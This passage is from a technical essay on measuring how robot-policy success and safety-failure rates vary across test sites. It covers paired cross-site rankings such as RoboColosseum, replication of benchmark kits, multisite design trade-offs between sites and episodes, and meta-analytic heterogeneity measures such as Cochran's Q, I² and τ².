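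*RoboChallenge* (2025), which describes a service that tests outside policies on its own robots, reports that measured success can range from 0% to 100% with the same objects, task and model. It traces part of this variation to the people running the tests. When three groups of testers ran the same models, the recorded success rates varied considerably, even over many attempts. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of how to collect robot training data, compares success rates only within one round of testing because the surroundings can drift from day to day. If the tester and the date can change scores that much within one building, a raw gap between two buildings could easily reflect either of them.

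### Comparisons at 124 sites

Nguyen and colleagues used the paired design on a much larger scale in RoboColosseum. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, they ran 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, with up to 30 full-time operators. The sites included homes in Malaysia, factories in China, and offices, libraries, food courts, dormitories and parks. They tested five policies trained to control robots and three general-purpose models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) that used camera images to select one movement at a time. Most of the ranking results are for the SO-101, a cheap desktop arm; the Franka, a research-grade arm; and a pair of YAM arms that work together.

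Within a comparison, the two models had the same robot, instruction, objects, starting position and time limit. Between comparisons nearly everything could change, and the 5,699 comparisons used 5,699 different tasks. To turn them into a ranking, the team modelled the probability q that policy p succeeds on task t as

ln(q / (1 − q)) = θₚ − βₜ,

where θₚ is the policy's ability and βₜ is the task's difficulty. If both models fail, the estimated difficulty goes up, and if both succeed, it goes down. The operators also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The model uses the rating as a first guess, and assumes that the difficulties of tasks with the same rating vary around a typical value with a variance that Nguyen's team writes as τ².

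This τ² describes how much tasks differ when people have rated them equally hard, not how much results vary between sites. The model has no term for the site. If the light in one kitchen makes every policy perform worse, the tasks there look more difficult, and βₜ includes the kitchen's effect. This doesn't harm the ranking, since both policies faced the same kitchen, but the fitted model can't separate the effect of the site from the difficulty of the task.

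The test most relevant to sites measured how stable the ranking of models was. The team randomly split the sites into two halves, keeping all comparisons from each site together, and ranked the models separately in each half. Over many such splits, about 85% of pairs of models kept the same order in both halves on the Franka and YAM arms, but only 59% did on the SO-101.

Eight models form 28 pairs, and two unrelated rankings would order about 14 of them the same way. Agreement of 85% (about 24 pairs) is good, but the order of the other four or so depends on which sites the evaluators visited. Agreement of 59% (16 or 17 pairs) is not much better than chance.

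Sites may matter more for the SO-101, but it is also possible that the models are so close in ability on that arm that chance decides their order, or that there are too few comparisons to separate them. Nguyen and colleagues say that reliability depends on the amount and distribution of the evidence. Splitting the comparisons at random, without regard to site, would help test these explanations. If agreement then rose well above 59%, the sites would be responsible, and if it didn't change, they probably wouldn't be. The team reports that random subsets of the comparisons match, on average, 90% of the pairs in the full ranking with 1,123 comparisons and 95% with 4,755. But each subset is part of the full data it is compared with, so these figures can't show whether the sites are responsible.

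### Why 124 sites give no between-site variance

Nguyen and colleagues don't report success or failure rates for individual sites, and such rates would be very noisy. The average site had 46 comparisons, or 92 episodes, which is 11 or 12 episodes per model, all on different tasks. If a model's true success rate were 10%, the rate measured over 12 episodes would have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points from chance alone. If a model harmed something in 6% of episodes, most sites would record one such event or none for that model.

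With 124 sites, a random-effects model can give a reasonable estimate of how much the sites differ, even though the numbers at each one are small. The bigger obstacle is that the model needs a count of failures and episodes for each site, and some way to separate the difficulty of a building from the difficulty of the tasks people chose to try there. The difficulty ratings might help with that separation if operators in different buildings used the scale in the same way.

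The success rates were also very low. No model succeeded in more than 13% of its attempts in any of the six task categories, and the overall success rate on tasks rated 9 or 10 was 0.4%. A low accident rate at these sites would therefore be weak evidence that a more capable robot would be safe in the same buildings, because that robot would have more chances to do harm.

The scores also do not separate safety stops from other failures. Operators could stop an attempt that risked damaging the robot or the objects around it, and the team scored every stopped attempt as a failure to complete the task. The effect is clearest in a second part of the study, in which five robot policies were trained on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 set tasks and then allotted 25 attempts at each task. Operators stopped one policy, LingBot-VLA v2, for safety after a single attempt to put a cup in a drawer. They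 stopped another, GR00T N1.7, after nine attempts to take a bowl out of a microwave. The team scored the remaining 24 and 16 attempts as zero without running them.

Both results appear as 0% success and 0% progress, with a footnote about the stop. LingBot also has 0% success and 0% progress at putting a marker in a pen holder, a task on which it used all 25 attempts. This scoring is defensible for ranking abilities, because none of these attempts accomplished anything. But the scores don't distinguish the safety stops, which are the most important events in the data for a safety evaluator, from attempts that may have failed harmlessly. A table of safety stops by site would have been far more useful to that evaluator.

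### The case for pooling, and where it stops

RoboArena and RoboColosseum make a strong case for pooling results across sites if the aim is to choose between policies. A developer who tests two versions of a policy in one laboratory may pick the one that happens to suit that laboratory, rather than the one that works better where people will use it. Spreading the same number of paired tests over many buildings makes the result depend less on any one building, without losing precision if the buildings affect both versions equally. Evaluators can also learn more from each test by choosing which models to compare. Nguyen and colleagues gave priority to pairs of models whose order was still uncertain, and reached about 90% agreement with their full ranking after 400–500 comparisons, compared with about 1,000 when they chose pairs uniformly.

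The argument works because a paired comparison removes the effect of the site, and for the same reason it can't be stretched to failure rates. Write the log-odds of a safety failure at site i as μ_A + u_Aᵢ for policy A and μ_B + u_Bᵢ for policy B, where the u terms are what the site adds for each policy. A paired test at that site measures the difference,

(μ_A − μ_B) + (u_Aᵢ − u_Bᵢ).

If each site makes both policies worse by the same amount, the last bracket is zero and the better policy performs better at every site, however much the sites differ. More generally, if each policy has between-site variance τ² and the two site effects have correlation ρ, the variance of the last bracket is 2τ²(1 − ρ). A stable ranking shows that this variance is small compared with the gap between the policies, but τ² may still be large if ρ is close to 1.

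One policy can be safer than another at nearly every site even when the failure rates of both vary widely between sites. Suppose that each policy's log-odds of failure have a standard deviation across sites (τ) of 1, that the correlation between the two policies' log-odds (ρ) is 0.95, and that policy A has twice the odds of failure of policy B at an average site. The difference in log-odds between the policies then has a standard deviation of only 0.32 across sites, and B is safer at about 99% of them. But across the middle 95% of sites, the odds of failure for either policy range from about one seventh to seven times the odds at an average site. Comparing only the rankings would not reveal this variation.

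The same thing can happen with the ten invented sites. Suppose the observed rates are the true ones and a new policy halves the odds of failure at every site.

| Site | Current policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Office 1 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Home 1 | 6.0% | 3.1% |
| Home 4 | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| Home 2 | 15.0% | 8.1% |

The new policy is safer than the old one at every site, so with enough episodes any two halves of the sites would rank the policies the same way. But the new policy still fails eight times as often in Home 2 as in Lab 1, and more often in Home 2 than the old policy did in Home 1. The ranking is enough for the family in Home 2 to decide to install the update if they already have the robot, but to decide whether to have one at all, they need to know its failure rate in their home, which is 8.1% with the new policy.

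Low agreement between rankings also doesn't show that failure rates vary between sites. If two policies each had a 6% failure rate at every site, chance would determine which one ranked higher in each half of the sites. So the 59% agreement on the SO-101 doesn't show that its failure rates vary more between sites than those of the other robots.

Published rankings are of limited use for choosing a safe robot because they rank task success and general preference, which are poor guides to safety. The order can also change once a policy has been trained at the customer's site. In the second part of RoboColosseum, the policies were trained on demonstrations that operators recorded at the test site. On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of five policies before this training and first after it. Across the three kinds of robot, only 13 of 30 pairs of policies kept their order. The tasks and the policies'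 starting versions also differed between the two parts, so the training may not fully explain the changes, but a buyer who plans to train the robot on site shouldn't rely on the earlier ranking.

### The same benchmark built twice

To learn whether failure rates differ between places, the same tasks have to be run in each place and the rates compared. *ArmnetBench v0.1* ran 2,518 attempts by seven policies on three installations in one room, but kept each task on a single installation so that the comparison between policies would be fair. As a result, according to the paper, nobody knows whether the rates would agree even between nominally identical installations.

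Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared results from two locations in *VLA-REPLICA*. Their benchmark is a kit costing about $1,050, with an SO-101 arm, two cameras, a set of objects and a photographer's light box around the workspace. The kit fixes the lighting and camera positions because the team found that success is sensitive to both. Someone new to the benchmark built a second copy at another location, and the team ran four policies there on the same tasks. Some tasks matched the policies' training, while others changed the objects or the request.

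| Policy | Trained tasks, original | Trained tasks, rebuilt | Changed tasks, original | Changed tasks, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| SmolVLA | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| π0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| π0.5 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

No average changed by more than three percentage points. This result is encouraging for the kit and suggests that careful instructions can remove much of the variation that comes from installing a robot. It is much weaker evidence that sites in general differ little.

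Part of the weakness is sampling noise. The best policy's success rate of 0.54 at the second location comes from 50 attempts, and its 0.53 at the first comes from 150. The standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so the true success rate at the second location could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points lower to 17 points higher than at the first. Success rates on individual tasks changed more than the averages did. At the new location, π0.5 stacked the blocks in three of five attempts, compared with a third of attempts at the original location, and folded the towel in four of five, compared with every attempt at the original. With only five attempts per task at the new location, these gaps could well be due to chance, and the close match between the averages could be too.

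More attempts at each site would reduce the noise in its measured rate, but two sites are too few to estimate reliably how much rates vary across sites. Suppose the true rates at the two sites were exactly 0.53 and 0.54. Their standard deviation would be only 0.7 percentage points, but two sites can have similar rates by chance even when rates vary widely across sites. If true rates across sites follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation extends to about 32 times the observed value, or about 23 points.

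In the invented data, failure rates at the ten sites range from 2% to 15%, but 10 of the 45 possible pairs of sites have rates within one percentage point of each other. An evaluator who tested only Home 3 and Home 4 would find rates of 9% and 10% and might conclude that the result replicates. The study of shelf units by Gläßer and colleagues has the same limitation because it covered only two laboratories.

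The two locations were also deliberately similar. The light box hides the room, so the cameras picked up few of the differences between the buildings. The experiment therefore measures how well people can copy an installation, and leaves out the differences in lamps, shelves and clutter found between homes. Huang and colleagues say that measuring the variability between sites would take more laboratories, more copies of the hardware and repeated trials.

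### Safety results from more than one home

Most safety results that compare different surroundings come from tests in which researchers varied the surroundings on purpose. *RoboPRO* (2026) tested three models in four environments, with and without clutter. The rate of collisions with other objects was 0.03 in tidy scenes and 0.27, 0.35 or 0.37 in cluttered ones, depending on the model. All three models also made unsafe contact during some of the tasks they completed. Homes differ in clutter, so this ninefold to twelvefold increase suggests that their collision rates will differ too. How much they differ depends on how cluttered real homes are, which can't be learned from an experiment where researchers added the clutter.

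HomeLoop, the simulation by ElMallah and colleagues, has the advantage of varying whole houses. Seven of its 20 tasks involve household hazards, and failing one of these is much closer to a safety failure than failing to find a pair of glasses. Each begins with a smoke or leak alarm, and the model has to work out the cause and respond correctly, for instance by switching off the stove before a pan catches fire, or by leaving it alone if someone is cooking.

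Gemma's success rate fell outside the original house mainly on hazard tasks and on requests such as fetching medicine. On hazard tasks, it fell from 70.6% in the original house to 47.1% in the ten further homes. The model passed 32 of 68 combinations of home and hazard task, and would have passed 48 if it had repeated its results from the original house. On requests, its success rate fell from 66.7% to 40.0%. Its success rate didn't change on tasks about callers at the door and residents who might have fallen. An overall success rate would have understated the drop on the tasks where mistakes are dangerous.

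The 70.6% figure is uncertain because it comes from a single run of seven tasks, weighted to match the mix of tasks in the other homes. Over two runs in the original house, the same model passed 64% of hazard tasks, and using that figure would narrow the gap to about 17 points. The team also tested only one model in the further homes, once per task, and only on tasks that a scripted program with full knowledge of the simulation had completed there. Restricting the tasks this way makes the comparison fairer, because the model can't avoid failing an impossible task. But it also leaves out problems that a real household would still have, such as a shelf that the robot can't reach.

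Across the ten homes, the share of tasks that Gemma passed ranged from 24% in one home (4 of 17) to 53% in the best ones. The homes vary no more than ten equally difficult homes would. A chi-squared test of whether the ten rates differ gives a value of 5.7, and chance alone would give about 9 on average. With 15 to 19 tasks in each home, chance gives each pass rate a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, so the test could miss real differences of 10 points.

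Most of the visible difference is therefore between the original house and the rest. The team designed the original house by hand for the benchmark, while software furnished the other ten from the floor plans of real Swiss apartments. The original house may have been easier, or the model may have done well there by chance. In both cases, results from that house were a poor predictor of results in the other ten. Many robotics teams are in a similar position because most of their results come from one building that they set up themselves.

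## How many sites, and how many episodes at each

A team testing a robot at several sites has to divide its budget between visiting more sites and running more episodes at each. Extra episodes at the same sites soon stop improving the estimate of the average failure rate, though they are usually easier to add because the robot is already installed and another hundred may take only an afternoon.

### The variance of an average over sites

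Suppose the team tests K sites with J episodes at each and averages the K observed rates. Let σ² be the variance of the true rates across sites. (It plays the same part as τ², but on the scale of the rates themselves.) The variance of the within-site noise averages w/J, where w is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The noise is uncorrelated with the true rates, so one site's observed rate has variance σ² + w/J. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, an article on medical trials that randomise people in groups, gives the same sum for the average of a group. If the sites are independent draws, averaging K of them divides the variance by K:

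variance of the average = (σ² + w/J) / K.

More sites reduce both terms, but more episodes per site reduce only the second. However large J becomes, the variance can't fall below σ²/K.

In the invented data, the ten observed rates have a variance of 17.2 squared percentage points. On the same scale w is 549, so luck accounts for 549/200, or 2.7, of that variance. That leaves 14.4 for σ², or a standard deviation of 3.8 points between sites. The standard error of the average is √(17.2/10), or 1.31 points, as calculated earlier, rather than 0.53.

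| Design | Total episodes | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 sites, 200 episodes each | 2,000 | 1.31 |
| 10 sites, 400 episodes each | 4,000 | 1.26 |
| 10 sites, unlimited episodes | – | 1.20 |
| 20 sites, 200 episodes each | 4,000 | 0.93 |

Doubling the episodes at the same ten sites barely reduces the error, but running those 2,000 extra episodes at ten new sites instead reduces it by nearly 30%.

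Trial statisticians often express this loss as an effective sample size. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, divide the number of observations by 1 + (J − 1) × ICC, where the ICC, or intracluster correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Here the ICC is 14.4/(14.4 + 549), or 0.026. Even this small ICC gives a divisor of 6.1 when J = 200 episodes per site. The 2,000 episodes therefore estimate the average about as precisely as 330 episodes in 330 different buildings would.

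The formula also gives the number of sites needed for a chosen precision. For a 95% margin of ±ε, Gläßer and colleagues derive the rule

K ≥ 1.96² × (σ² + w/J) / ε².

A margin of ±2 points would take 17 sites with 200 episodes each. Even with unlimited episodes it would take 14 sites, so ten are too few. The rule slightly understates the uncertainty when there are few sites, because the team has to estimate the variance from those same sites. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* recommends replacing the normal distribution with the t-distribution then. For ten sites, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.26. The 95% interval for the average becomes roughly 3.0% to 9.0%, three times as wide as the 5.0% to 7.0% from the pooled formula.

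### Adding the cost of a site

New sites cost more than new episodes, because someone has to find a willing household, transport the robot and install it. Let c be the cost of adding a site and e the cost of an episode. A budget T then pays for K = T/(c + eJ) sites, and the variance of the average becomes

(σ² + w/J)(c + eJ) / T.

When multiplied out, this has two terms that depend on J: σ²eJ, which grows with J, and wc/J, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

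best J = √(w/σ²) × √(c/e).

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the same rule for medical trials. The rule doesn't depend on the budget T, so a team with twice the money should visit twice as many sites and run the same number of episodes at each.

Suppose a site costs $500 and an episode costs $5. Then the best number of episodes per site is √(549/14.4) × √(500/5), or about 62. The original design of ten sites with 200 episodes each costs $15,000, and the following designs cost the same or slightly less.

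| Sites | Episodes per site | Total episodes | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25 | 600 | 1.23 |
| 18 | 66 | 1,188 | 1.12 |
| 15 | 100 | 1,500 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 1.31 |
| 6 | 400 | 2,400 | 1.62 |

Eighteen sites give a better estimate of the average than ten, with about 800 fewer episodes in total. Fifteen sites do almost as well as 18, so the exact optimum matters little. Running 200 episodes per site would be the best choice only if adding a site cost as much as running about 1,050 episodes, which might be true if the team had to ship the robot abroad.

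The team has to choose J before it knows σ². It can guess w fairly well, since a failure rate near 6% gives a value near 0.06 × 0.94, but σ² depends on how much the buildings differ, which is what the study is meant to measure. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* warns that underestimating the ICC can leave a study far too small. A pilot study won't necessarily help, because according to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*, the average pilot for a medical trial of this kind includes just eight groups of people, and typical pilots can't estimate even simple proportions with reasonable precision.

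Candel and van Breukelen (2026), in *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials*, recommend a more cautious method. The planners write down a plausible range for each unknown, find the worst case for each affordable design, and pick the design whose worst case is least bad. In the robot example, if the standard deviation between sites could be anything from 2 to 7 points, the worst case is 7, and the planners would choose about 33 episodes at each of 22 sites for the $15,000. If the true value is 3.8, this design is slightly less precise than the best possible one, with a standard error of 1.19 points instead of 1.12, but it protects against the worst case.

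### Random shelves in two laboratories

Gläßer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to their two robots, using random shelf layouts in place of sites. Their software leaves half of the twelve compartments in an IKEA KALLAX shelf unit empty and fills the rest with doors, drawers and other inserts. Each layout has a code that another laboratory can use to rebuild it. An attempt succeeds if the robot opens the door or drawer by at least 10 centimetres.

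The study had 568 attempts but few layouts. The Spot robot made 62 attempts on doors and 88 on drawers, with six layouts for each. The Stretch 3 robot made 130 attempts on doors over seven layouts and 288 on drawers over eight. About 150 of the Spot attempts took one person three days.

To detect a true difference of δ between two robots tested on separate layouts, each robot needs at least

K = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ² + w/J) / δ²

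layouts, where z₁ and z₂ depend on the error rates that the team will accept. The 2 is there because both robots' averages are uncertain. Gläßer and colleagues accepted a 10% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist and a 20% chance of missing a real one, which makes z₁ + z₂ about 2.49. They then worked backwards from the layouts they had. The smallest difference they could reliably detect was 33.3 percentage points for doors and 23.2 for drawers.

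Spot opened doors in 71% of attempts and Stretch in 18%, a gap well above the threshold. For drawers, the rates were 88% and 64%, and the gap of 24.4 points was only just above the threshold. After 376 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the drawer gap runs from 4.2 to 44.6 points. Halving the detectable difference would take about four times as many layouts.

These intervals cover variation between shelf layouts but not between buildings. The robot, its software and the laboratory all changed together, so the study can't separate Spot's advantage from its laboratory's. One researcher rebuilt the shared layouts in both places, which removes differences between builders but not between laboratories. If one robot's success rate varied between laboratories with a standard deviation of 10 points, testing each robot in a single laboratory would add an error with a standard deviation of 14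 points to the measured gap. Testing more shelves would not reduce that error. The gap for doors is probably large enough to remain clear despite it, but the gap for drawers might not be.

### Testing both robots under the same conditions

A paired comparison needs far fewer layouts, because a shelf's difficulty cancels just as a site's does. If the robots share a fraction f of their layouts, Gläßer and colleagues give the variance of the difference as

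2 × [(1 − f)σ² + w/J] / K.

With half of the layouts shared, the detectable difference fell from 33.3 to 25.6 points for doors and from 23.2 to 18.3 for drawers. Or the team could have kept the original detectable differences with about 40% fewer layouts. Sharing every layout would save more, but developers who know the layouts in advance may tune their robots to them, so Gläßer and colleagues suggest sharing only some.

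The formula assumes that a layout is equally hard for both robots. This is doubtful for a four-legged robot and a wheeled one, which may have trouble with different shelves. Pairing makes the comparison more precise when the same conditions are hard for both policies, and less precise when conditions that are hard for one are easy for the other. The second case could arise if one policy learned from images of dim rooms and the other from images of bright ones.

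*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) discusses this risk for tests that let evaluators stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Such tests can reduce the number of episodes by up to 70%, but their guarantees depend on independent trials. If every policy ran under the same conditions, one remedy is to keep the result of one randomly chosen policy for each condition and discard the others. With two policies, this discards half of the data, and the team recommends it only for data already collected. For a study of fixed size, it is simpler to calculate the difference within each pair and base the standard error on those differences, which accounts for the correlation between the two policies' results, whatever its sign.

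### When repeats are wasted

Repeated episodes reduce only the error that comes from chance, and sometimes there is hardly any. If a robot always fails in some situation, the variance p(1 − p) is zero, and one episode is as informative as a hundred.

*ROBOVAST* (Pasch, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small wheeled robot navigating five indoor maps. It varied factors such as the route, obstacles and sensor noise to create 5,480 scenarios, and ran each one 20 times. In the safety part of the study, a run failed if the robot came closer to an obstacle than its size and stopping distance allowed. Of the 10,065 failed runs, 94% came from scenarios in which all 20 runs failed. One run of each of those scenarios would have revealed the failure, and the other 19 could have been used to test new scenarios.

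Chance mattered much more in the other two parts of the study. When Pasch and colleagues degraded the robot's laser sensor and checked whether it lost track of its position, only 33% of failures came from scenarios that always failed. When they measured how far the robot strayed from the best path, 35% did. A single run would often have missed a scenario that fails, say, three times in 20. The 94% is probably high because the safety scenarios included large blocks placed directly in the robot's path. It comes from one simulated robot and may not be typical of homes.

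A team could run a few episodes of each task first, then repeat only the tasks with mixed results. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this in *JustRUA*, which tested ways for the model GPT-6 Astra to control a simulated two-armed robot on 42 tasks. After eight trial rounds, they gave the 23 most variable tasks four layouts each and the other 19 tasks one. These 111 episodes gave a steadier overall score than 126 episodes spread evenly. They averaged the results within each task before calculating the overall score, so the repeated tasks didn't count for more.

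This works well for a fixed list of tasks, where the only question is how the robot does on those tasks. Sites, however, are a sample from a larger population, and consistent results in one home don't show how results vary between homes. Consistent failure is a good reason to stop repeating a task, but a short run of successes is not, because it can easily miss rare failures. If the true failure rate is 6%, three episodes in a row will be free of failures 83% of the time, and 20 in a row 29% of the time.

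Repeats are also necessary when the question is about one task or one building. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, runs ten episodes per task and warns that a success rate near 50% on a single task is then uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task for drawing conclusions about individual tasks. Similarly, measuring how safe the robot is for the family in Home 2 requires episodes in Home 2, even if they add little to the estimate of the average over all homes.

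### Episodes that share a run or a day

The term w/J assumes that episodes at one site are independent, but often they aren't. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that robot trials may be correlated because they share setups or operators, or because the robot runs continuously.

The dependence is even stronger when nobody resets the scene between jobs. In the simulated factory tasks of *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a robot does one job after another, such as moving containers onto a conveyor, and each job starts from the scene the last one left. A badly placed container can obstruct several later jobs, so the framework treats the whole run, rather than each job, as the unit of statistical analysis.

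Ignoring such dependence can make results look much more certain than they are. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) tested models that predict what happens next in a video, on 27,000 trials cut from 704 videos. Treating the videos rather than the trials as the independent units made the confidence intervals up to 2.12 times as wide. At that factor, the 27,000 trials are equivalent to about 6,000 independent ones. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports a more extreme case from its own work, in which 3,200 overlapping recordings of a robot's movements came from only four independent ones. It now reports the number of independent units beside every interval.

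Accounting for dependence between results doesn't always change the conclusions. In *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026), a study of robot safety, resampling whole tasks instead of episodes widened the intervals, but the six main effects remained significant and only one small effect lost significance. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that counting dependent results as independent narrowed its intervals by a factor of 1.42 on average and changed one verdict in 16. It also warns that intervals are unreliable with very few independent units, such as four.

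For robots in buildings, the day is often the natural unit. If a site's failure rate moves from day to day with variance ω², and the team spreads its J episodes evenly over D days, the variance of the site's observed rate is

σ² + ω²/D + w/J.

If the daily standard deviation is 3 points, running all 200 episodes on one day gives an error of about 3.4 points around the site's long-run rate, compared with 1.7 if the episodes were independent. The 200 episodes then give less precision than 50 independent ones would. Spreading them over ten days, 20 a day, reduces the error to 1.9 points, about what 150 independent episodes would give. This costs nothing extra if the robot stays in the building anyway.

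The standard error of 1.31 points for the overall average holds in either case, because it comes from the observed spread of the ten site averages, which includes any effect of the day. But the estimate of how much sites differ would be too high if the team tested each site on only one day. Of the 14.4 squared points attributed to differences between sites, 9 would come from differences between days, and the standard deviation of the lasting differences between sites would be 2.3 points instead of 3.8.

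### Measuring the spread takes more sites

Ten sites give a usable average but only a rough idea of how much sites differ. If true rates follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between sites runs from about 2.3 to 7.4 points. At the low end, nearly all sites would have failure rates fairly close to 6%, while at the high end, rates of 15% or more would be common.

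A single unusual site can also change the estimated spread between sites a lot. Removing Home 2 lowers the average failure rate from 6.0% to 5.0% and the standard deviation between sites from 3.8 to 2.4 percentage points. The standard deviation depends on squared distances from the average, so the most extreme sites influence it most. A small sample may include too many of these sites or none.

With 200 episodes at each site, the team would need about 30 sites to estimate the average to within a quarter of its value (6.0% ± 1.5 points), and about 45 to estimate the standard deviation between sites with the same relative precision. The figure of 45 comes from a normal approximation and would be higher if a few buildings were far more dangerous than the rest.

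The best number of episodes per site also depends on which of the two the team wants to measure. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), a paper on testing programs that write software, proves that if a new test condition takes no more resources than a repeat, running every condition once gives the most precise average. Robot evaluators are in nearly the same position when software generates their simulated houses. But one yes-or-no result per house can't show how much failure rates differ between houses. A 6% failure rate in every house and a 100% failure rate in 6% of the houses would both produce about six failures in 100 houses.

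The team needs repeated episodes at each site to separate real differences between sites from chance, and more than it would need to estimate the average alone. At $500 a site and $5 an episode, the best design for estimating the standard deviation between sites has about 108 episodes per site, compared with 62 for estimating the average. Fifteen sites with 100 episodes each would be a sensible compromise, close to the best design for both.

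## Estimating how much failure rates differ between sites

Chance causes part of the spread in failure rates between the ten invented sites, and on the percentage scale one subtraction removed that part. *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites* (2024) uses the same kind of correction for trials run at many sites. Meta-analysts usually do the subtraction on the log-odds scale, which takes a few more steps because the amount of noise on that scale depends on how many failures a site had.

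### From failure counts to Q

For a site with y failures in n episodes, the observed log-odds are x = ln(y/(n − y)), and the variance of x due to chance is approximately

v = 1/y + 1/(n − y).

At Home 2, x is ln(30/170), or −1.73, and v is 1/30 + 1/170, or 0.039. At Lab 1, x is −3.89 and v is 0.255, more than six times as large. Both sites ran 200 episodes, but Lab 1 had only four failures, so one more or one fewer would change its log-odds far more.

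| Site | Failures | Log-odds (x) | Variance (v) | Weight (1/v) | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1 | 4 | −3.89 | 0.255 | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Lab 2 | 6 | −3.48 | 0.172 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Lab 3 | 5 | −3.66 | 0.205 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Office 1 | 8 | −3.18 | 0.130 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Office 2 | 10 | −2.94 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| Office 3 | 7 | −3.32 | 0.148 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| Home 1 | 12 | −2.75 | 0.089 | 11.3 | 0.4 |
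| Home 2 | 30 | −1.73 | 0.039 | 25.5 | 17.4 |
| Home 3 | 18 | −2.31 | 0.061 | 16.4 | 1.0 |
| Home 4 | 20 | −2.20 | 0.056 | 18.0 | 2.4 |

The next step is a weighted average of the log-odds. Each site gets the weight w = 1/v, so noisy sites count for less, and the average m comes to −2.56. Cochran's Q adds up the squared distances from that average, using the same weights:

Q = Σ w(x − m)².

If every site had the same true rate, each site would contribute about 1, and Q would be about 9 (the degrees of freedom, or the number of sites minus one). Here Q is 47.1. Chance alone would produce a value that high less than once in a million studies, so the true rates differ between sites. Home 2 contributes more than a third of the total.

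The average of −2.56 is a step in calculating Q and should not be reported as a failure rate. It converts to 7.2%, well above the pooled 6.0% even though every site ran the same number of episodes, because sites with more failures have smaller variances and therefore larger weights. *Using Multisite Experiments to Study Cross-Site Variation in Treatment Effects* (Bloom, Raudenbush and colleagues, 2016), citing *Learning About and From Variation in Program Impacts Using Multisite Trials* (Raudenbush and Bloom, 2015), warns that a weighted average is reliable only if the weights are unrelated to the quantity being averaged. Its example is a group of schools in which the best are also the most popular, and so have the largest samples. With failure counts, the formula for v makes the weight depend on the rate.

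Q tests whether the sites differ at all, and its result depends heavily on the size of the study. If true failure rates vary as much as they seem to in the invented data, a study of ten sites with 200 episodes each would give a significant Q about 95% of the time, but a study of three sites with 50 episodes each would give one only about 23% of the time. A team running the smaller study would probably conclude that its sites were alike. *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan* (Veroniki and McKenzie, 2024) cites a survey of 57,397 medical meta-analyses, which found that heterogeneity was larger on average than people assumed, but that analyses of few studies often failed to detect it.

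In a very large study, by contrast, Q can be significant even when the true differences are negligible, as *Comparison of commonly used methods in random effects meta-analysis* notes. With 2,000 episodes at each of 100 sites, Q would almost certainly be significant even if 95% of the sites had true failure rates between 4.5% and 6.5%.

### Why I² rises with the number of episodes

I² is the share of the observed variation that is not due to chance:

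I² = (Q − 9)/Q = (47.1 − 9)/47.1 = 81%.

I² compares the real spread between sites with the noise, so it goes up when the noise goes down, even if the real spread stays the same. Unlike Q, it doesn't automatically grow as the team adds sites. Many people read it as a measure of how much sites differ, and treat anything over 50% as a lot. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity*, a review of recent methods, says that fixed thresholds like this have no theoretical justification.

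To see how large this effect is at the invented sites, suppose the spread of their true rates stays the same (τ² = 0.40, calculated below) and only the number of episodes changes.

| Episodes per site | Typical Q | I² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18.5 | 51% |
| 100 | 28.1 | 68% |
| 200 | 47.1 | 81% |
| 800 | 162 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 390 | 98% |

I² nearly doubled even though no building became more or less dangerous. The same I² can also correspond to very different spreads in failure rates, and the difference would matter a great deal to a family deciding whether to have the robot. An I² of 51% means that 95% of sites have true failure rates between about 1.6% and 16% if there are 50 episodes per site, but between about 4.5% and 6.5% if there are 2,000.

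Rücker, Schwarzer and colleagues found the same pattern in *Undue reliance on I2 in assessing heterogeneity may mislead* (2008), using data from 70 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. They simulated larger versions of the trials while keeping the real heterogeneity constant. I² rose from 18.6% to 96.0% as the trials became 64 times as large, but the estimates of τ² varied between 0.008 and 0.028 with no trend.

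They also point out that it is easy, in such a demonstration, to mistakenly keep the observed results and pretend the samples were larger. With more data, each site's observed rate would move towards its true rate. If someone copied the ten observed rates into a table with 2,000 episodes per site, the estimate of τ² would rise to 0.49, because chance variation in the original counts would look like real differences between sites.

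A low I² is particularly weak evidence in a safety study that sites have similar failure rates. *Evolution of Heterogeneity (I2) Estimates and Their 95% Confidence Intervals* explains that a lack of statistical power is likely to make I² too low, especially when there are few events, and safety failures are usually rare. If a short pilot in five homes gives an I² of 0%, the homes' failure rates may still differ several-fold.

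### τ² and what it means in failure rates

The between-site variance, τ², is the quantity that the evaluators actually want, because it doesn't systematically grow with the number of sites or episodes. The simplest estimate, from DerSimonian and Laird, takes the part of Q that chance doesn't explain and converts it into squared log-odds:

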